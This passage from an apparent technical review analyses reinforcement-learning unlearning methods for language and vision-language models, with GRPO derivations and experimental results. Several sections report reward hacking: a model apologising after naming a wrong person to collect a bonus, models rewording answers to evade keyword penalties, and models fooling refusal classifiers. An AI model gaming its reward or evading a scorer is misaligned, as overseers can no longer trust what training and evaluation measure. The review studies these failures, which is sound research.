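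π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives R(y) = β log( π\*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β log Z. Putting this into the first formula leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the unique optimum. For any two answers,

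π\*(y) / π\*(z) = ( π_ref(y) / π_ref(z) ) · exp( (R(y) − R(z)) / β ).

When two answers have equal rewards, the exponential is 1, and they keep the proportions they had in the reference model.

Suppose the reference model calls the animal a dog in 90% of its answers, an animal in 5%, a spaniel in 4% and a rabbit in 1%, and that each answer uses its word once. With a penalty of 0.3 and β at 0.01, the weight of "dog" shrinks by a factor of e³⁰, or about ten trillion. The other three words aren't penalised, so they keep their weights of 0.05, 0.04 and 0.01, which become shares of about 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10. A search for the listed words would indicate complete forgetting, but 40% of the answers would still reveal the dog by calling it a spaniel. The penalty would remove some information, since 94% of the answers revealed a dog at the start.

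These shares would shift with the reference model. A copy made after HFRU's first stage, for example, would leave "rabbit" with more.

GRPO's objective differs from J. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, show that GRPO without clipping would not settle at π\*, partly because it divides rewards by their standard deviation and partly because its KL estimate acts during optimisation like the KL divergence with the two models swapped. Their solution still multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that depends on its expected advantage, so answers with equal scores keep their relative probabilities. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reaches the same result for binary rewards such as PURGE's. If each round of unclipped GRPO finds its exact optimum, all passing answers share one multiplier and all failing answers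 share another.

Real training may produce different proportions. An allowed answer that is already common turns up in more groups and gets reinforced more often, which could increase its lead over the rarer ones. More importantly, the calculation assumes that each answer's probability can be set separately, whereas a neural network produces all of them from shared parameters. Zaradoukas and colleagues argue that penalising whole answers therefore also suppresses the contexts in which the forbidden words tend to occur. This is plausible for HFRU's encoder-only training, because a change to the image vectors that makes "dog" less likely could easily make "spaniel" less likely too. The shares of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 are predicted for an ideal optimum from invented starting values, and no one has measured them in a trained model.

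## Rewarding broader terms, refusals and judged forgetting

A keyword penalty makes "dog" less likely but doesn't favour "an animal" over "a rabbit" or "a spaniel". Several methods therefore also reward answers that a model that had forgotten dogs might give, such as a broader term or a refusal. Another option is to have a second language model judge whether each answer reveals the concept.

### A bonus for "animal"

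HFRU adds a fixed bonus when an answer about a forget-set picture contains a broader term, which makes the full score

R(y) = −λ · N(y) + μ · B(y).

Here B(y) is 1 if the answer contains any word from a second list and 0 if it doesn't, and μ is 0.5. For animals, the second list contains "animal", "pet", "creature", "mammal" and "beast", and the rare words "zoon" and "suckler". An answer that uses "animal" five times gets the same bonus as one that uses it once.

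The five descriptions of a spaniel from the previous section now score as follows.

| Word in the answer | Penalty | Bonus | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog", twice | −0.6 | 0 | −0.6 | −1.42 |
| "puppy" | −0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.60 |
| "animal" | 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.59 |
| "rabbit" | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.22 |
| "spaniel" | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.22 |

"Animal" now gets by far the largest advantage, whereas the penalty alone gave the last three answers +0.75 each. "Rabbit" and "spaniel" still get slightly positive advantages because the dog words pull the group's average below zero. Once the dog words have gone, in a group with three "animal" answers, one "rabbit" and one "spaniel", each "animal" would get +0.82 and the other two answers −1.22 each. The bonus therefore eventually discourages a bare "spaniel", which the penalty alone would not.

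But "a spaniel, a friendly pet" earns the full bonus. It contains no listed dog word, and "pet" is on the second list, so it scores 0.5, the same as "an animal". During HFRU's training, the model has to describe the whole picture, so its answer can easily include both a breed and a broader term. "A large grey animal with a trunk and tusks" also earns the full bonus. If the program matches strings of letters, as the word lists suggest, "a spaniel on a carpet" would earn it too, because "carpet" contains "pet".

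For the ideal learner described earlier, the bonus makes answers with a broader term overwhelmingly likely but does not change their relative proportions. Suppose the reference model writes only "an animal" in 5% of its answers and mentions both a spaniel and a pet in 0.5%. At the optimum, about 9% of answers would still mention the spaniel.

The bonus can also outweigh the penalty. "A dog, a much-loved pet" scores −0.3 + 0.5 = 0.2, more than an answer that mentions neither a dog nor a broader term. This can't happen with faces, where each use of the surname subtracts 0.6.

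The abstraction reward also works differently for faces. The only word on Jia and colleagues' list is "sorry", with no broader terms for Alex Ferguson such as "a man" or "a football manager". The face experiment therefore rewards the model for refusing, or at least for apologising.

### The hallucination lemma

Jia and colleagues also offer a proof that the bonus makes object hallucinations rarer. They compare two ideal learners, one trained with the penalty alone and one with both the penalty and the bonus. In the formula for the ideal optimum, the bonus multiplies the weight of every answer that contains a broader term by K = exp(μ/β), which is e⁵⁰ with their settings. This raises the total weight of all answers, as long as the reference model sometimes uses broader terms. A hallucinated answer gets no bonus, so its weight stays the same and its share of the total falls.

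The weak step in the proof is the claim that hallucinated answers contain no broader term "by construction". Under the paper's definition, an answer is hallucinated if it mentions at least one object missing from the picture, which doesn't rule out a broader term. For a photograph of a dog, "a rabbit, a lovely pet" meets that definition and earns the bonus.

Dropping the assumption gives an exact condition for when the conclusion holds. For the learner trained with the penalty alone, let h be the probability that an answer hallucinates, b the probability that it contains a broader term, and q the probability that it does both. With the bonus, the hallucination rate becomes

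h′ = (h − q + K·q) / (1 − b + K·b).

h′ is lower than h exactly when q/b < h, that is, when answers with a broader term hallucinate less often than answers in general. When K is as large as e⁵⁰, h′ is almost equal to q/b.

Suppose that under the penalty alone, 30% of answers contain a hallucination and 10% contain a broader term. If 1% contain both, the bonus lowers the hallucination rate to 10%. If 4% contain both, it raises the rate to 40%, because "a rabbit, a lovely pet" earns the same bonus as "an animal".

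The weaker condition is quite plausible for animals, since a model that writes "animal" often does so in place of a specific name. It is less safe to assume when the rewarded word is "sorry", which can follow a wrong name as easily as replace one.

### Removing one reward at a time

To see what each part of the score contributes, Jia and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-VL-3B three times on each task, once without the penalty, once without the bonus and once without the reward for retained concepts. The table gives results as percentages, and its forgetting and retention columns cover the original, reworded and yes/no questions, in that order.

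| Training | Forgetting | Retention | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, full score | 99.25 / 99.75 / 99.50 | 99.51 / 96.80 / 96.80 | 0.25 |
| Animals, no penalty | 78.75 / 91.50 / 90.25 | 99.13 / 97.04 / 96.18 | 1.75 |
| Animals, no bonus | 97.75 / 98.25 / 94.75 | 99.26 / 97.17 / 94.70 | 27.00 |
| Animals, no retain reward | 99.00 / 99.75 / 98.50 | 95.81 / 93.84 / 89.66 | 0.25 |
| Faces, full score | 99.67 / 99.67 / 96.33 | 99.71 / 99.57 / 99.29 | 1.34 |
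| Faces, no penalty | 99.67 / 99.67 / 51.00 | 99.57 / 99.86 / 99.71 | 2.00 |
| Faces, no bonus | 99.67 / 99.67 / 81.33 | 99.71 / 98.00 / 93.43 | 99.67 |
| Faces, no retain reward | 99.33 / 99.67 / 93.33 | 80.57 / 83.29 / 85.43 | 0.67 |

The drop to 78.75% without the penalty makes sense, because nothing then discourages the word "dog", and "a dog, a much-loved pet" scores as well as "an animal". On faces, the bonus alone kept names out of answers to open questions, perhaps because an apology leaves little reason to add a name. The much lower yes/no result shows that the penalty still mattered for faces.

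Removing the bonus hardly affected forgetting on the open questions, but it raised the hallucination rate from 0.25% to 27.00% for animals and from 1.34% to 99.67% for faces. Without the bonus, the model confidently named a wrong person in 299 of the 300 forget-set test pictures of faces.

Jia and colleagues attribute this to a lack of guidance towards a suitable broader term. That is part of the explanation, but the first stage alone had already produced hallucination rates of 29% and about 87%. GRPO without the bonus then left the first rate almost unchanged and raised the second. With the bonus but without the first stage, GRPO produced no hallucinations on either task. The experiment therefore shows that the bonus repairs the damage from the first stage. It doesn't measure how often a penalty alone would lead a model to invent objects, which would take a run with neither the bonus nor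 the first stage.

Another model, Qwen3-8B, assigns the hallucination score and is given each answer along with the concept the picture shows. It is instructed to flag an animal caption only if the caption confidently identifies the main subject as exactly one specific animal other than the target. A caption that mentions the target counts as failed unlearning but not as hallucination. "A spaniel" would probably pass this test, since a spaniel is a dog, and it would also pass HFRU's keyword search. A model could therefore score well on both measures without using a broader term.

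On open questions, the retain reward mostly made the model better than it had been before unlearning at recognising what it was supposed to keep. The model trained without this reward named the retained animals and objects in 95.81% of their pictures and the retained people in 80.57%, compared with 95.69% and 80.57% before unlearning. Leaving the reward out did clear damage only on the yes/no questions about faces, where retention was 85.43%, compared with 99.29% originally.

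### Apologising for the bonus

Reward hacking means raising a score in a way that defeats its purpose. Qwen3-VL-4B's apologies in the face experiment are an example. In one answer, the model identified the person as the French politician Jean-Marc Ayrault, immediately called that incorrect, wrote that it would look at the picture again and eventually apologised for its mistake.

Under HFRU's scoring, this is a perfectly good answer. The wrong name is not penalized because only the three forgotten surnames are on the penalty list, and "sorry" earns 0.5, the same as a plain refusal. The answer is also a counterexample to the lemma's assumption, because it contains both a hallucination and the rewarded word.

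The remedy was to add plain refusals to the first stage. After that stage alone, the hallucination rate was about 67%, no lower than before, probably because the remaining examples still taught wrong names. But the rate fell sharply in the second stage, presumably because the first had made plain refusals common enough for GRPO to reinforce.

The scoring rule stayed the same, so a wrong name followed by an apology would still earn the full bonus. The remedy works by changing which answers the model tends to produce, so the problem might return with a different model or set of faces. Withholding the bonus from any answer that names a person would be a more direct fix, but it would require a program that can recognise names in general, since no list could cover everyone the model might wrongly name.

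### Learning when to refuse

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *RULE*, made refusal the main goal of unlearning, using text-only models and the famous people in RWKU. They first fine-tuned a model on written refusals such as "I don't know the answer about Stephen King". The model then tended to refuse similar questions that it should have answered, so they trained it further with reinforcement learning on questions about King and questions about other people. GPT-4o-mini wrote the second set by changing the person in each King question, for example to J. K. Rowling, while keeping the wording as close as possible.

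For a question about King, the score is

R(y) = 0.5 · [contains a refusal phrase] + 0.5 · [names King],

where each bracket is 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise. For a question about someone else, the model gets half a point for not refusing and another half if its answer shares enough words with the original model's answer.

Zhang and colleagues reward answers that include the person's name, which PURGE penalises, so that the refusal is tied to the right person. "I don't know anything about Stephen King" scores 1, while "I don't know" scores 0.5. But "Stephen King wrote *Carrie*" also scores 0.5. If the program accepts a refusal phrase anywhere in the answer, "I'm not sure, but I think Stephen King's first novel was *Carrie*" scores 1. The rule would make even less sense for photographs of faces, where naming the person in a refusal answers the question.

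On Llama-3-8B, training with GRPO lowered the average overlap with the correct answers from 76.9% to 27.7%. The best of the older methods, SimNPO, reached 40.1%. But GRPO lowered scores on related subjects somewhat more, from 87.6% to 73.7%, while the older methods left them between 75% and 81%. RULE also had no advantage over plain NPO on adversarial prompts, scoring 38.3% compared with NPO's 35.3%.

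Both supporting parts of the method were necessary. Without the written refusals, overlap with the correct answers fell only to 71.4%, which fits the support limitation described earlier. When the researchers replaced the similar questions about other people with unrelated ones, the score for the forgotten person fell to 19.9%, but the score on related subjects also fell to 23.6% because the model had become far too ready to refuse.

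These scores measure whether the correct answer appears in the reply. A model that retains information about *Carrie* but outputs "I don't know" gets the same score as one that has lost it. RULE is therefore good evidence that reinforcement learning can train fairly precise refusals, but much weaker evidence that the model has lost any information.

### ASRU's scoring rule

Guang and colleagues applied the same idea to vision-language models in ASRU. Their main benchmark pairs pictures with profiles of 500 invented people. They fine-tuned the models on these profiles, then tried to remove 5% of them, the forget set. Changing one weight matrix made refusals possible, but before GRPO began, only about 5% to 8% of Qwen3-VL-4B's sampled answers to forget-set questions were refusals.

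GRPO then used the following scores, and the conditions were checked from top to bottom. The second column is for questions about people to be forgotten, and the third is for similar questions about people to be kept.

| Answer | Forget | Keep |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the correct answer | 0 | 1 |
| Contains a refusal phrase | 1 | 0 |
| Partly overlaps with the correct answer | 0.5 if overlap is above 0 and below 0.4 | 0.5 if overlap is above 0.6 |
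| Anything else | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The measure of overlap is ROUGE-L. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, ignoring any other words in between. If that sequence has L words and the two texts have m and n words, the usual formula is

ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n).

Suppose the correct answer is "She works as a marine biologist in Lisbon", and the model replies "Her job involves studying ocean life in Portugal's capital". The only shared word is "in", so the overlap is 2 · 1 / (8 + 9), or about 0.12, and the reply scores 0.5. If the same reply began with "I'm not sure, but", it would count as a refusal and score 1. The reply "He paints portraits" reveals nothing about the correct answer and shares no words with it, so it scores 0.1.

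Guang and colleagues require some overlap so that garbled text does not earn half marks, and they cap the overlap to discourage near-copies of the correct answer. But a thorough paraphrase is likely to have low overlap. Like HFRU's bonus, the rule rewards off-list rewording whenever the model happens to produce it.

ASRU reduced how often the models gave the original answers. On Qwen3-VL-8B, multiple-choice accuracy for the forgotten people fell from 55.0% to 30.8%, and the overlap between free-form and correct answers fell from 0.600 to 0.398. No older method got below 43.2% or 0.537. For the retained people, accuracy rose slightly, from 51.6% to 53.7%, and overlap fell from 0.570 to 0.540. The change in multiple-choice accuracy is useful evidence because the reward never directly favored wrong choices on these questions, although a model that has learned to refuse may also fail to pick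 an option.

Neither stage achieved much alone. The overlap for forgotten people was 0.577 after the change to the weight matrix alone and 0.553 after GRPO alone. Without the similar questions, the overlap was 0.225 for forgotten people but also 0.227 for retained ones, much as in RULE.

Guang and colleagues also had language models grade the answers from 0 to 5, with higher scores for less leakage. Every judge ranked ASRU first, but their scores for it varied widely. GPT-4o-mini gave it 3.04, GPT-5.1 gave it 4.60 and Claude 4.5 gave it 1.98. Three human annotators averaged 4.37. GPT-4o-mini agreed closely with the annotators on whether a refusal suited the question, but only moderately on leakage. This is worrying for anyone who wants to use a judge's scores as the training signal.

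### Judging the meaning

Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, did use a judge in training, again with text-only models. They asked whether a model could reinvent a classic algorithm, such as Dijkstra's shortest-path method, after losing the ability to recall it. Each sampled answer scores 1 if DeepSeek-V4-Flash judges that it is readable and reveals no knowledge of the algorithm, and 0 otherwise.

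A judge of this kind should recognise that a spaniel is a dog. Its rule would give 1 to "animal" and "rabbit" and 0 to the other three of the five descriptions from earlier, for advantages of +1.22 and −0.82. It could also catch "the animal barking at the postman", which no reasonable keyword list would cover. But "rabbit" now gets the same score as "animal", because the judge checks only disclosure and readability. Preventing hallucination would also require checking whether the answer is true of the picture. Jia and colleagues' hallucination judge already does something close to this, but they use it only to evaluate the finished model. Balbastre and colleagues have tried a more detailed rubric as a reward for text-only models.

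Like RULE, the method needed a first stage of supervised training on written refusals. Zhao and colleagues tested three models on 20 algorithms each. The judge checked both the models' written reasoning and their final replies, and found no disclosure in an average of 96%, 94% and 90% of test answers for the three models. Dijkstra's algorithm was the hardest to suppress in all three, with no disclosure in 72% to 82% of answers.

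The same judge model scored the answers in training and in testing, so these rates could be too high. If DeepSeek-V4-Flash tends to miss a certain kind of hint, GRPO will reinforce answers that contain it, and the final test will miss it too. The judge also ran at a sampling temperature of 1.0, so its verdicts on the same text could vary at random. If five answers are all clean but the judge wrongly fails one, that answer gets an advantage of −2, the same as if it were the only leak in the group.

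The programming tasks check forgetting without relying on the judge, because a solution has to pass tests within a time limit. After unlearning, none of the three models succeeded without hints on nine of the 20 algorithms. But Qwen3-4B-Thinking still succeeded in 93.8% of attempts at the Huffman coding task without hints, although the judge had found no disclosure in 98.3% of its answers about that algorithm. The model may have worked out the method afresh or retained it, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that unlearning does not guarantee complete removal.

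The researchers also tried blocking only the words associated with an algorithm's name while a model wrote its answer, without any training. This lowered the average success rate by 23.2 percentage points, but the models still solved at least one task for 92.5% of the algorithms on average. After judge-based unlearning, the two models that reason before answering solved at least one task for only 50% and 55% of the algorithms. The experiments used partly different models, but a gap this large suggests that the judge-based training suppressed considerably more than the names.

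## Whether models reword their answers to escape a keyword penalty

A model asked to describe a photograph of a spaniel can avoid HFRU's listed dog words in four ways: it can write "a spaniel", which rewords the answer with a term not on the list; write "a rabbit", which is wrong; write "an animal", which is true but less specific; or refuse to describe the picture. A pure keyword score rewards all four equally, so only experiments can show which one a trained model uses. The most direct evidence comes from text-only models. Small ones mostly refused or avoided the subject, while larger ones kept revealing information, sometimes without naming the person it concerned. No one seems to have measured this in a vision-language model.

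### Four rewards for the same task

Balbastre and colleagues, at the University of Valencia, trained Qwen2.5 text models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each run made one model forget one of ten people from RWKU, including Bruce Lee, Karl Marx, Serena Williams and Tony Blair. They compared four rewards, each with and without a supervised first stage, for a total of 320 runs.

The keyword reward uses PURGE's rule and word lists, giving 1 to an answer with no listed term and 0 to any other. Zaradoukas and colleagues compiled the lists from a different model's answers, so the lists may lack words that Qwen2.5 would use. Balbastre and colleagues argue that the terms describe the people rather than the model, and that reusing them avoided tuning the simplest reward to the model under study.

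The anti-refusal reward adds a bonus for answering:

R(y) = 0.4 · F(y) + 0.6 · N(y) · F(y).

Here F is the keyword reward and N is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the answer is not a refusal. The whole score is still 0 if the answer contains a listed term. The refusal reward is the same classifier's estimate of the probability that the answer is a refusal. For the rubric reward, a language model judges what the answer reveals.

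Suppose the question is which martial art Bruce Lee created (Jeet Kune Do, the "way of the intercepting fist"). The table shows what four answers would score if none contained a listed term and both the classifier and the judge worked as intended.

| Answer | Keyword | Anti-refusal | Rubric | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A style named after intercepting a fist" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "He created aikido" | 1 | 1 | 0 or 0.1 | 0 |
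| "I can't answer that" | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| A general account of how martial arts developed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Only the rubric rewards a general answer more than every alternative. The anti-refusal reward discourages refusing, but not rewording or answering incorrectly.

### The rubric

The refusal classifier runs first, and any answer it labels a refusal scores 0. GPT-5.4-nano then receives the person's name, the question and the answer, and labels each of five statements true or false. A program assigns the score for the first condition in the following list that applies.

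| Condition | Score |
|---|---|
| Reveals information specific to the person | 0 |
| Centres on the person, the question or a disguised version of the expected answer | 0.1 |
| Evades the question but still gives useful information | 0.2 |
| Evades the question and gives no useful information | 0 |
| Gives no useful information | 0.4 |
| Is useful but unrelated to the broader topic | 0.6 |
| Is useful and discusses the broader topic | 1 |

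The judge's instructions define leakage as anything that helps to answer the question about the person, even without the name or the exact words. An answer reworded to avoid the listed keywords therefore still counts as leakage, if the judge recognises it. Evasion includes apologies, boilerplate, filler and incoherent text.

None of the rubric's five statements concerns whether an answer is true. A 7B model received full marks for its answer to a question about Bruce Lee's martial art and his influence on entertainment. The answer never mentioned him and instead discussed taekwondo, aerobics and action films. It also listed *The Last Samurai* among films featuring karate, though that film is about samurai and their swords. Balbastre and colleagues acknowledge that the answer is generic and contains questionable details. The rubric selects for broader answers, but their accuracy depends on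 what the model would say anyway.

### What the models did

For each person, the researchers kept 60 questions out of training. They collected one answer to each, always taking the most probable next token. GPT-5.6-luna, which had no part in the training, then assigned six independent labels. These record whether the answer names the person, reveals information specific to them, directly helps with the question, says something useful about the broader topic, refuses or avoids the subject, and drifts into another language. (The median for language drift was zero throughout.)

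Before any training, the median model named the person and revealed information about them in every answer. The table shows results after the first stage alone, and after the first stage followed by GRPO with each of the two rewards that use the keyword list. Each figure is the median percentage of answers across the ten people.

| Model | Training | Names the person | Reveals information | Useful on broader topic | Refuses or avoids |
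|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | First stage only | 49.2 | 55.0 | 62.5 | 40.0 |
| 0.5B | Keyword | 0.0 | 2.5 | 5.8 | 98.3 |
| 0.5B | Anti-refusal | 38.3 | 57.5 | 90.8 | 20.0 |
| 1.5B | First stage only | 79.2 | 80.0 | 91.7 | 10.0 |
| 1.5B | Keyword | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 99.2 |
| 1.5B | Anti-refusal | 21.7 | 30.8 | 97.5 | 37.5 |
| 3B | First stage only | 91.7 | 89.2 | 95.0 | 8.3 |
| 3B | Keyword | 23.3 | 32.5 | 60.0 | 73.3 |
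| 3B | Anti-refusal | 21.7 | 45.0 | 95.0 | 32.5 |
| 7B | First stage only | 96.7 | 97.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| 7B | Keyword | 35.0 | 50.0 | 95.8 | 18.3 |
| 7B | Anti-refusal | 28.3 | 36.7 | 97.5 | 45.8 |

With the keyword reward, the two smallest models revealed almost nothing because they hardly answered at all. This is an easy way to earn the reward, since a short refusal is much less likely than a long answer to include a listed term. Balbastre and colleagues found that the keyword and refusal rewards generally led to shorter answers than the other two rewards.

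The 7B model, by contrast, seldom refused and usually said something useful about the broader topic, but half of its answers still revealed information about the person. The median share that directly helped with the question was 55.8%. The model's behavior before GRPO may explain part of this. After the first stage, the 0.5B model already refused or avoided the subject in 40% of its answers and the 7B model in none, and GRPO can reinforce only what a model sometimes does. But the 1.5B and 3B models started with almost the same refusal rate and ended up far apart, so the starting rate can't be the only cause.

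The rubric reward kept disclosure low at every model size, with medians of 0.8%, 3.3%, 1.7% and 1.7% from smallest to largest. At least 98% of the answers were useful on the broader topic. Between 61% and 83% were labelled as refusal or avoidance, but that label includes changing the subject, which the rubric encourages. With the refusal reward, the 7B model refused or avoided the subject in 95% of answers and revealed information in 6.7%.

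The comparison somewhat favours the rubric. The first-stage examples were general answers of the kind the rubric prefers, and the researchers ended that stage when enough sampled answers earned full marks from the rubric, so they do not claim that the rubric would do better from a neutral start. Training with the rubric also lowered scores on TriviaQA, a test of general factual questions, at all four model sizes. At 7B, the score fell from 0.428 after the first stage to 0.328, compared with 0.441 under the keyword reward. Perhaps a model that learns to avoid answering questions about Bruce Lee directly also becomes less direct on other subjects.

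RWKU scores a reply by how much of the correct answer's wording it reproduces, and by that measure the keyword reward would have looked more effective than the rubric. For the 3B model, this overlap fell by 0.316 with the keyword reward and by 0.218 with the rubric. Yet the keyword model revealed information in 32.5% of its audited answers, compared with 1.7% for the rubric model. A refusal and an answer that conveys the fact in new words may both have low overlap, so the benchmark can't show which of them lowered the score.

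### Rewording or incomplete suppression

A low rate of naming combined with a high rate of disclosure would be evidence that the 7B model learned to reword its answers. Its 50% disclosure rate alone could also mean that it failed to learn the rule. An answer such as "Bruce Lee created Jeet Kune Do", which the reward would have given 0 during training, shows incomplete suppression.

The results tentatively suggest that models reword their answers to escape the penalty. After the first stage, the three larger models named people and disclosed information about them at nearly equal rates. GRPO then reduced naming more than disclosure. With the anti-refusal reward, the 3B model's median rate of naming fell by 70 percentage points and its rate of disclosure by 44. The 0.5B model named people less often than after the first stage but revealed slightly more about them.

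These medians may come from different people, so subtracting them doesn't necessarily give the gap between disclosure and naming for any one person. But if disclosure exceeded naming by less than 15 points for all ten people, the medians would also differ by less than 15 points. With the keyword reward, the 7B model's medians differ by exactly 15 points, so for at least one person, it revealed information without giving the name in at least nine of 60 answers. By the same argument, the 3B model trained with the anti-refusal reward did so in at least 14 of 60 answers for at least one person.

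Making refusal less rewarding raised disclosure from 2.5% to 57.5% at 0.5B, from 0.8% to 30.8% at 1.5B, and from 32.5% to 45.0% at 3B. It lowered disclosure at 7B, where the keyword model rarely refused. This suggests that the low disclosure of the small keyword models depended on refusal, and that the keyword list itself did little to stop them from disclosing information when they answered.

Still, an answer that discloses information without naming the person may not be off-list rewording. The naming label covers the person's name, aliases and misspellings, whereas PURGE's lists also contain works, places and other characteristic terms. "He created Jeet Kune Do" reveals information without naming anyone, but if "Jeet Kune Do" is on the list, the answer is another case of incomplete suppression. Balbastre and colleagues do not report how many of the audited answers contain a listed term,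 and their published examples include none from the plain keyword reward. Searching the audited answers for the listed terms would show how much of the gap is off-list rewording.

The 7B keyword model's disclosure rate also varied widely across the ten people, with the middle half ranging from about 14% to 62%. Each combination had only one training run, so chance in training could account for some of that spread.

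### Runs without a first stage

The supervised first stage used examples that taught the models to leave out names. The instructions for writing those examples list answering the original question "with names removed" as bad style. A model trained on these examples may be less inclined to reword its answers than one trained only with the penalty.

Runs that started from the original models avoid this problem, but they also produced almost no rewording. With the keyword reward, the median refusal or avoidance rate was 100% at both 0.5B and 1.5B. At 3B and 7B, the models didn't start to learn from the keyword reward, and sampling 16 or 32 answers per question instead of eight didn't help in pilot runs. The models named the person so consistently that there was rarely a better answer to reinforce.

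The rubric did no better from this starting point. It produced a learning signal for five of the ten people at 0.5B, two at 1.5B, one at 3B and none at 7B. In the 3B run that passed the test for learning, rewards varied within enough groups to keep the run going, but the final model still named the person in every answer and revealed information in 98% of them.

Two sample answers show another kind of rewording, in which models learned to exploit a scorer's gaps, at least where the scorer was a classifier. A 1.5B model trained with the anti-refusal reward, without a first stage, was asked how the Industrial Revolution shaped Marx's view of capitalism. It apologised, cited an "Edict on Maintaining Internet Information Security", explained that political topics could be controversial and offered to help with something else. This was clearly a refusal, but the classifier did not label it as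 one, so the model escaped the penalty for refusing. A 7B model trained with the refusal reward was asked about Marlon Brando's influence on acting and replied "This method is transformative." The classifier accepted this as a refusal, although it was not one.

### How reliable the judges are

All of these results depend on GPT-5.6-luna's labels, which Balbastre and colleagues do not compare with human judgments. The audit and the rubric reward use different models, so the reward model isn't used to check itself. But both models come from OpenAI and could miss the same kinds of hint.

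A different judge was fairly reliable at identifying plain disclosures when checked against human readers. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) used Qwen3.5-27B to split each correct answer into separate facts and grade whether a text model's reply disclosed none, part or all of each fact. On 192 facts checked by humans, agreement with the judge on full disclosure reached a kappa of 0.86, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge found full disclosure 4.1 percentage points less often than the humans did, though the uncertainty range for that difference includes zero. Agreement was lower in the other categories, and a reworded answer that only hints at a fact is more likely to count as partial disclosure.

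A judge's instructions also determine what counts as success. *Decouple to Forget* (2026), another study of text models, tells its judge to count a paraphrase or partial disclosure as a leak, and to pass refusals and clearly different or fictional facts. Such a judge would catch "a style named after intercepting a fist", but it wouldn't distinguish the refusal "I can't answer that" from the false answer "He created aikido". The Valencia audit labels refusals separately but has no label for false answers, so it can't show how often a model escaped the penalty by giving one.

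The audit could also understate disclosure, because it checks only each model's most probable answer. *Leak@k* (2025) argues that unlearned text models still leak when they sample each word according to its probability, as chatbots usually do. A model whose most likely reply is a refusal might name Jeet Kune Do on the third or fourth attempt.

### What HFRU's scores can and cannot show

Jia and colleagues use the same word list in training and testing, so replacing "dog" with "spaniel" counts as forgetting. In their main animal experiment, 99.25% of descriptions contained no listed word, and their hallucination judge flagged 0.25% for confidently naming a wrong animal. The remaining descriptions, nearly 99% of the total, could contain broader terms, refusals, hedged guesses or off-list rewordings, which neither score distinguishes.

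The hallucination judge might catch a few rewordings by accident. It would probably accept "a spaniel" as a mention of a dog, although the paper describes the test as counting any specific animal outside the word list as a hallucination. The 0.25% rate shows that off-list breeds were very rare only if the judge flags such answers. A description such as "a furry animal with floppy ears, barking at the postman" would pass regardless, since the prompt gives "a furry animal" as an example of an acceptable answer.

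The yes/no questions offer some indirect evidence against rewording. A model that had only switched from "dog" to "spaniel" would probably still say yes when asked whether the picture contained a dog. HFRU's model gave an answer other than yes 99.5% of the time, while still saying yes to about 97% of the questions about retained objects. This makes wholesale rewording unlikely, but it doesn't show what the model's descriptions contain.

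Retention scores have a similar weakness because their word lists accept broader terms. An answer counts as recognising a guitar if it contains "instrument", a house if it contains "building" or "place", and a person if it contains "figure" or "someone". A model that had become vague about everything could therefore keep much of its retention score. The list for giraffes contains only "giraffe", so at least some of the test requires a specific name.

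### Vision-language studies that judge meaning

No published study appears to have trained a vision-language model with a keyword penalty and then judged its answers by meaning. In the nearest work, *SAUCE*, Geng and Li used GPT-4o to judge whether a model's open answers showed it had forgotten a concept, but their method involves no reward. ASRU, which is also close, had judges grade leakage in free-form answers, but its training score was based on refusals and overlap with the correct answer.

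*Rethinking Post-Unlearning Behavior of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) comes closest to separating the ways a model can avoid a disclosure. Kim, Yang and Jung first asked a model about photographs of celebrities to see how it describes people it doesn't recognise. Answers with the right name averaged about four proper nouns and fewer than one colour word. Answers without it had almost no proper nouns and averaged 2.7 colour words, because the model described hair and clothes instead. A true but less revealing answer about a face would therefore be something like "a woman with dark, wavy hair".

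Their method, PUBG, trains the model towards descriptions like that one. The researchers obtain these descriptions by prompting the original model to forget the person and concentrate on what is visible. They also train the model away from recorded answers that give biographical details. A vision-language judge, given the person's Wikipedia page, then rates how much private information the new answers contain.

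The judge gave PUBG and four older methods the same score, 1.0, the best available. Their answers to a question about a photograph of Rihanna differed widely. Gradient ascent produced the word "known" repeatedly, and NPO returned nothing. A model trained on randomly chosen answers identified her as Donald Trump, a model trained to refuse refused to answer, and PUBG's model described her hair, complexion and makeup. Other ratings separated the methods. For one of the two models tested, PUBG scored 3.4 for informativeness and the refusing model 1.0, while the model trained on random answers got the worst possible score for hallucination, 5.0.

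A judge given the person's Wikipedia page should also detect a description such as "a singer from Barbados who founded a cosmetics company". The top privacy scores suggest that these five methods didn't produce that kind of answer. But none of the five rewarded a model merely for avoiding listed words, so the result doesn't carry over to HFRU. Applying a similar judge to HFRU's descriptions would answer the question without changing the training. The judge would see only the text and determine whether it reveals that the picture shows a dog.

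### When rewording is the goal

In 2023, Kassem and colleagues proposed DeMem to stop text models from reciting passages of their training data. As Zaradoukas and colleagues describe it, DeMem gave a higher reward the less an answer resembled the original passage, which encouraged the model to paraphrase while keeping the meaning. The survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that Kassem and colleagues tested DeMem on two families of models, GPT-Neo and OPT.

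Kassem (2023), in *Mitigating Approximate Memorization in Language Models via Dissimilarity Learned Policy*, had already tried the idea alone. He gave GPT-Neo models 50 tokens of a training passage and had them write the next 50. He trained the models with PPO, and in the simplest version the reward was 100 minus a score for how many short word sequences the continuation shared with the real one.

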